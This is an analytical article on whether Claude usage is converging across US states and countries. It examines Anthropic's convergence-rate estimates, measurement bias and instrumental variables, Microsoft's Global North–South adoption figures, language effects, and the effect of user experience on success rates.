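The estimate uses Anthropic's index of Claude use per working-age person, on which the average state scores 1. In the model, every state moves towards 1 at the same proportional rate:

$$A_{s,t}=A_{s,t-1}^{\beta}\quad\text{or}\quad \ln A_{s,t}=\beta\,\ln A_{s,t-1}$$

Here A is the index for state s in quarter t, and β is between 0 and 1. The logarithm of the index, or log gap, is zero for an average state, positive for a leading one and negative for a lagging one. Each quarter, the log gap shrinks to β times its previous value. If β is 0.77, a state with an index of 2 falls to 1.71 after one quarter, and a state at 0.5 rises to 0.59.

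The log gap halves every ln(0.5)/ln(β) quarters. Small differences in β therefore have large effects on the forecast:

| β | Time to close half the log gap | Time to close 90 percent | Index after two years, starting from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 17 years | 57 years | 1.90 |
| 0.89 | 18 months | 4.9 years | 1.31 |
| 0.86 | 14 months | 3.8 years | 1.23 |
| 0.77 | 8 months | 2.2 years | 1.09 |

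Anthropic chose 0.99 as its benchmark for older technologies because that value roughly matches the 50 years that Kalyani and colleagues estimated jobs in new technologies take to spread.

Anthropic estimated β for Claude by comparing one week of conversations in August 2025 with one week in November. A regression of each state's November log gap on its August log gap gave 0.77, or 0.76 when larger states counted for more. The forecast of about two years is based on these estimates.

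In the model, usage approaches equality but never reaches it, so the forecasts are roughly the time it would take to close 90 percent of the log gap. In August 2025 the index was 18 times as high in Washington, D.C., as in Mississippi. Closing 90 percent of that log gap would still leave people in D.C. using Claude about a third more than people in Mississippi.

### How random error can look like convergence

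A regression of this kind can show convergence where there is none. Suppose use stays the same in four states, but each measurement of the log gap is randomly 0.2 too high or too low.

| State | Computer workers | True log gap | Measured in August | Measured in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | Many | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | Few | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| D | Few | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

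The regression estimates β by multiplying each state's August figure by its November figure, adding up the products and dividing by the sum of the squared August figures. The result is 0.64/0.80, or 0.8, which implies that half the gap will disappear in about nine months. The true β is 1, which means the gap is not closing. The estimate is too low because states with extreme August figures tend to have errors that exaggerated their gaps, and those errors don't tend to recur in November. Statisticians call this attenuation bias.

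Anthropic dealt with the problem by using each state's mix of occupations as an instrument. In the example, states A and B, which have many computer workers, average 0.4 in both months, while C and D average −0.4. The difference between the two groups is 0.8 both times, so this comparison gives the correct β of 1. It works because employment statistics come from a separate source and are unrelated to the errors in the Claude data. Anthropic's own instrument measures how closely a state's occupations match the tasks in Claude conversations.

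With the instrument, β rose to 0.89, or 0.86 when larger states counted for more. At those values, 90 percent of the gap would close in four to five years. But these estimates are less precise. Only the 0.89 was statistically distinguishable from 1, and only at the 10 percent level, so convergence could be much slower.

The Gini coefficient is a useful separate check. In the example, the four November figures are the August figures in a different order, so measured inequality has not changed. Random error of a constant size lowers the estimate of β but does not lower the Gini coefficient. Among the real states, the coefficient fell from 0.37 to 0.32 in three months. A fall of that size fits a β of about 0.86, so Claude use probably became more even.

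### The revision in March 2026

Convergence had slowed by February 2026. *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), Business Data Solutions' notes on Anthropic's March report, gives Gini coefficients of 0.37 for August, 0.31 for November and 0.29 for February. Anthropic's January report gave 0.32 for November, but with either figure, the coefficient fell less between November and February than between August and November.

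Anthropic also calculated the top five states' share of the index total for all states. That share fell from 30 percent in August to 24 percent in February. It would be about 10 percent if all 50 states and D.C. were equal. The top ten's share fell from 40 to 38 percent between November and February.

The new forecast of 5 to 9 years is less of a change than it appears, because the January and March ranges compare different things. The ends of January's range came from regressions without and with the instrument. According to a footnote by Anthropic, March's range runs from 5 years when larger states count for more to 9 years when all states count equally. If the March figures also use the instrument, the comparable forecasts rose from about 4 years to 5 with the first weighting, and from about 5 years to 9 with the second. The gap between the two March forecasts suggests that large states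 were converging faster than small ones.

Each measurement also covers a single week. The February week overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users, and the August week fell in the summer holidays, when students had less reason to use Claude. Three weeks are too few to distinguish a trend from the effects of such events.

There has been no further estimate of whether the gaps are closing. Anthropic's June 2026 report used continuous samples instead of one-week samples and did not include a new estimate. In mid-November, Anthropic's index dashboard still listed June 26 as its latest update. Microsoft first published state and county estimates in 2026, so there is not yet a long series to compare with Anthropic's.

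### Will every state end up equal?

The model assumes that every state will eventually reach an index of 1. This is doubtful, because D.C. will probably continue to have more programmers and office workers than Mississippi. States may instead be converging on different long-run levels, as Griliches's corn districts did.

A few months of data are not enough to distinguish the two possibilities. Suppose a state's index falls from 2 to 1.85 in the first quarter. The table shows what happens next if the index's long-run level is 1, and if it is 1.5.

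| Time since the start | Long-run level of 1 | Long-run level of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| 6 months | 1.73 | 1.75 |
| 1 year | 1.54 | 1.63 |
| 2 years | 1.31 | 1.54 |
| 5 years | 1.07 | 1.50 |

The two paths differ by only 0.02 after six months, but after five years one state is close to average and the other still uses Claude 50 percent more than average. Different long-run levels would cause convergence to slow, as it did in February, but one slower quarter is weak evidence for them.

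Anthropic included a constant in its regression and found that it was close to zero, as the model requires. This suggests that the average state is heading for about 1, but it doesn't show whether each state is.

### Problems with the instrument

For the instrument to work, a state's occupations must affect its November use only through its August use. But they could also affect how fast use grows. If programmers keep finding new uses for Claude as it improves, use will grow faster in states with many programmers, and the estimate of β will be too high. If Claude is becoming useful to other occupations, the estimate may be too low for long-run forecasts, because that change may happen only once.

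The state index covers only Claude.ai, the consumer version of Claude, so it misses coding done through other versions. Anthropic reports that coding has been moving from Claude.ai to its API, which developers use to connect software to Claude and which also carries traffic from its programming tool, Claude Code. Between August 2025 and February 2026, computing tasks fell by 18 percent as a share of Claude.ai conversations.

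This alone could make states look more equal. Suppose that only computer workers have computing conversations and that everyone has other conversations at the same rate. If programmers move to a product that the index leaves out, and computing falls from 41.5 to 34 percent of the conversations it counts, the index for a state with two and a half times the usual share of computer workers falls from 1.62 to 1.51. The gap narrows even though people in other states use Claude no more than before.

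The correction also seems large for random error alone. To explain the whole rise in β from 0.77 to 0.89, random error would have to account for about 13 percent of the variation between states in August. Given how much states differed, a state's index would typically be off by roughly 25 percent. Sampling error would be that large only if the sample had about 16 conversations per state, and Anthropic sampled a million worldwide. A few heavy users or an unusual week could add to the error in small states. But part of the correction may come from occupations affecting growth directly, in which case 0.89 would also be biased.

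### Is Claude spreading ten times faster than older technologies?

Anthropic's January report described the pace as roughly ten times that of economically important technologies in the twentieth century. The March revision would lower this to between five and ten times, and the comparison has other weaknesses.

The 50-year figure measures how long job postings take to spread evenly across 917 urban areas, but people can use a technology long before employers advertise for skills in it. Anthropic compared the 50 states and D.C., and state averages hide differences between cities and rural areas. Mississippi, for example, could reach the national average through more use in Jackson while its rural counties stayed far behind.

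The index also covers only Claude, so it rises when people in a lagging state switch from ChatGPT, even if no one there has adopted AI for the first time. Use of a company's product would also become more even as the company expanded beyond an early base of programmers, regardless of how AI use as a whole was changing. Generative AI almost certainly reached ordinary users faster than electricity did, but Anthropic's estimate is not a good measure of how much faster.

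### No sign of catching up between countries

Gaps in Claude use between countries have not narrowed as they have between American states. Anthropic found that inequality between countries barely changed from August to November 2025. By February 2026 it had risen slightly. The 20 countries with the highest Claude use per person accounted for 48 percent of population-adjusted use, up from 45 percent. The Gini coefficient rose from 0.46 to 0.50, according to Business Data Solutions.

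Income predicts Claude use much better across countries than across American states. A country with 1 percent more income per person has about 0.7 percent more use per person. At that rate, a country with ten times another's income per person would have about five times its use per person. If this pattern holds, poorer countries may have to become richer before they catch up.

Microsoft measures the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product, which is closer to adoption. The table combines figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) with second-quarter figures reported by IT之家. "North" and "South" mean the Global North and Global South, roughly the richer and poorer countries.

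| Period | North | South | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between the Global North and South as widening, which is true in percentage points. But the ratio of the North's rate of use to the South's has hardly changed, and it would be falling if the South were catching up. This suggests that AI use is growing at about the same proportional rate in poorer countries as in richer ones, from a lower level.

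The South gained 3.1 percentage points in about a year. At that pace, it would need two more years to reach the North's early 2025 level, a lag of about three years. That is short compared with the lags for older technologies, but it will grow if adoption in the South levels off before then.

Internet access could explain a large part of the gap. By Microsoft's figures, 90.1 percent of people in the North are online, compared with 65.7 percent in the South. If the South had the North's level of access, and its internet users were as likely to use AI as they are now, AI use there in early 2026 would have been 21.1 percent instead of 15.4, closing nearly half the gap. But Microsoft uses internet access to adjust its estimates of AI use, so the link between the two is partly a result of its method. People still offline may also be poorer or less educated than those already online, and less likely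 to use AI once connected.

### Languages and fast-growing countries

AI use has grown quickly in some countries. Between June 2025 and early 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 43 percent in South Korea, 36 percent in Thailand and 34 percent in Japan. In percentage points, South Korea gained about 11, reaching 37.1 percent, and Thailand gained about 3, reaching 12.4 percent, according to a September 2026 report by the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์.

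Microsoft attributes much of this growth to models that work better in Asian languages. On a standard knowledge test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 50 percent of questions correctly in Japanese in 2023, 20 percentage points below its score in English. By August 2024, GPT-4o scored about 80 percent in Japanese, 9 points below its English score. In South Korea, use of ChatGPT surged after the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean.

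This resembles what Griliches found with hybrid corn, where farmers in Alabama had to wait for a hybrid suited to Alabama. Someone who speaks only Japanese may likewise have had good reason to wait. But the evidence is mostly about timing. GPT-5 improved in many ways at once, and Japan's government introduced policies to encourage AI over the same period. A stronger test would compare languages in which a new model improved a lot with those in which it improved little.

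### Can experience preserve a lead?

Even if every place had the same share of users, people who started early might get more from AI because they had learned how to use it. Anthropic tested this by comparing people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with more recent users. The experienced users' conversations succeeded 73.1 percent of the time, compared with 66.7 percent for the others, according to Business Data Solutions. Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded.

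Experienced users also used Claude more for work and were more likely to refine a result over several exchanges, while newer users more often handed over a task and took the first answer. Experienced users' requests required more education to understand.

The two groups may succeed at different rates partly because they ask for different things. In Anthropic's regression, experience was associated with a success rate about 5 percentage points higher. The difference was about 3 points when comparing people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 points when the regression also accounted for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use.

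These adjustments do not show that people learn, because early users may have been more capable from the start, and those who got poor results may have left. Suppose 100 people join. Half succeed in 80 percent of their conversations, half succeed in 60 percent, and nobody improves. The average for new users is 70 percent. If 10 of the more successful users and 30 of the less successful ones leave within six months, the average among those who remain is 73.3 percent. Departures alone raise the average by 3.3 points, which is about as large as the difference that remained after Anthropic's adjustments.

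Anthropic acknowledges both problems. Following the same people from their first week would largely solve them, since it would show whether each person's success rate rises. A better study would give randomly chosen people access six months before others and compare the two groups on the same tasks.

Even if the whole difference were due to learning, its direct effect on regional gaps would be modest. If 80 percent of users were experienced in one state and 40 percent in another, the two states' success rates would differ by about 2.6 percentage points. By comparison, the index of Claude use was up to 18 times as high in some states as in others. The difference in success rates would disappear once the second state's users had gained the same experience, unless early users kept learning at the same pace. Newer models might speed this up by requiring less skill from users.

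Experience could have a larger and more lasting effect if it changed what people and firms did. A company that learned early how to reorganise its work around AI might grow, attract skilled staff and draw suppliers to the area. Success rates in chat conversations would capture little of this. Anthropic's evidence also does not show that better-educated places get better results. Across American states, conversations succeeded more often where requests required more education, but the link was not significant after accounting for other features of the conversations. Across countries, conversations succeeded less often where requests required more education.

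### Few occupations in poorer countries

A gap in AI use could also last if AI spreads to fewer kinds of work in some places. Comin and Mestieri found that, among technologies before AI, newer ones reached poor countries with shorter delays, but the gap in how intensively countries used them grew. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) matched Claude conversations in more than 100 countries to occupations to look for a similar limit on AI.

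The index measures how concentrated Claude use is in well-paid occupations. It is zero if use is spread across occupations in proportion to the number of workers in each, and it approaches 1 if all use is in the best-paid occupations. The United States scored 0.49 and Tanzania 0.98. Fewer than 5 percent of workers in Tanzania are in professional occupations, so nearly all the measured use there matched the work of a very small group.

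The contrast arises partly because professionals make up a smaller share of workers in Tanzania than in the United States. Under the standard formula for such an index, if professionals did all the AI-assisted work, a country where they were 5 percent of workers would score 0.95 and one where they were 30 percent would score 0.70. Tanzania would therefore score higher even if professionals in both countries used Claude in the same way.

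Some of the apparent "professional" use in Tanzania may be students' homework. Fan and Nguyen classify each conversation by its task, so help with coursework counts as teachers' work, which is professional. Anthropic found that coursework makes up a larger share of Claude use in poorer countries than in richer ones.

Use has been broadening in a growing number of countries. The index fell in 32 of 108 countries between August and November 2025, and in 53 of 110 over the next three months. It was more likely to fall where English is an official language. Fan and Nguyen suggest that models are trained on more information about how institutions work in those countries, because English dominates the training text. Their data cover only Claude, so they caution that the broadening may partly reflect Claude attracting a wider range of customers.
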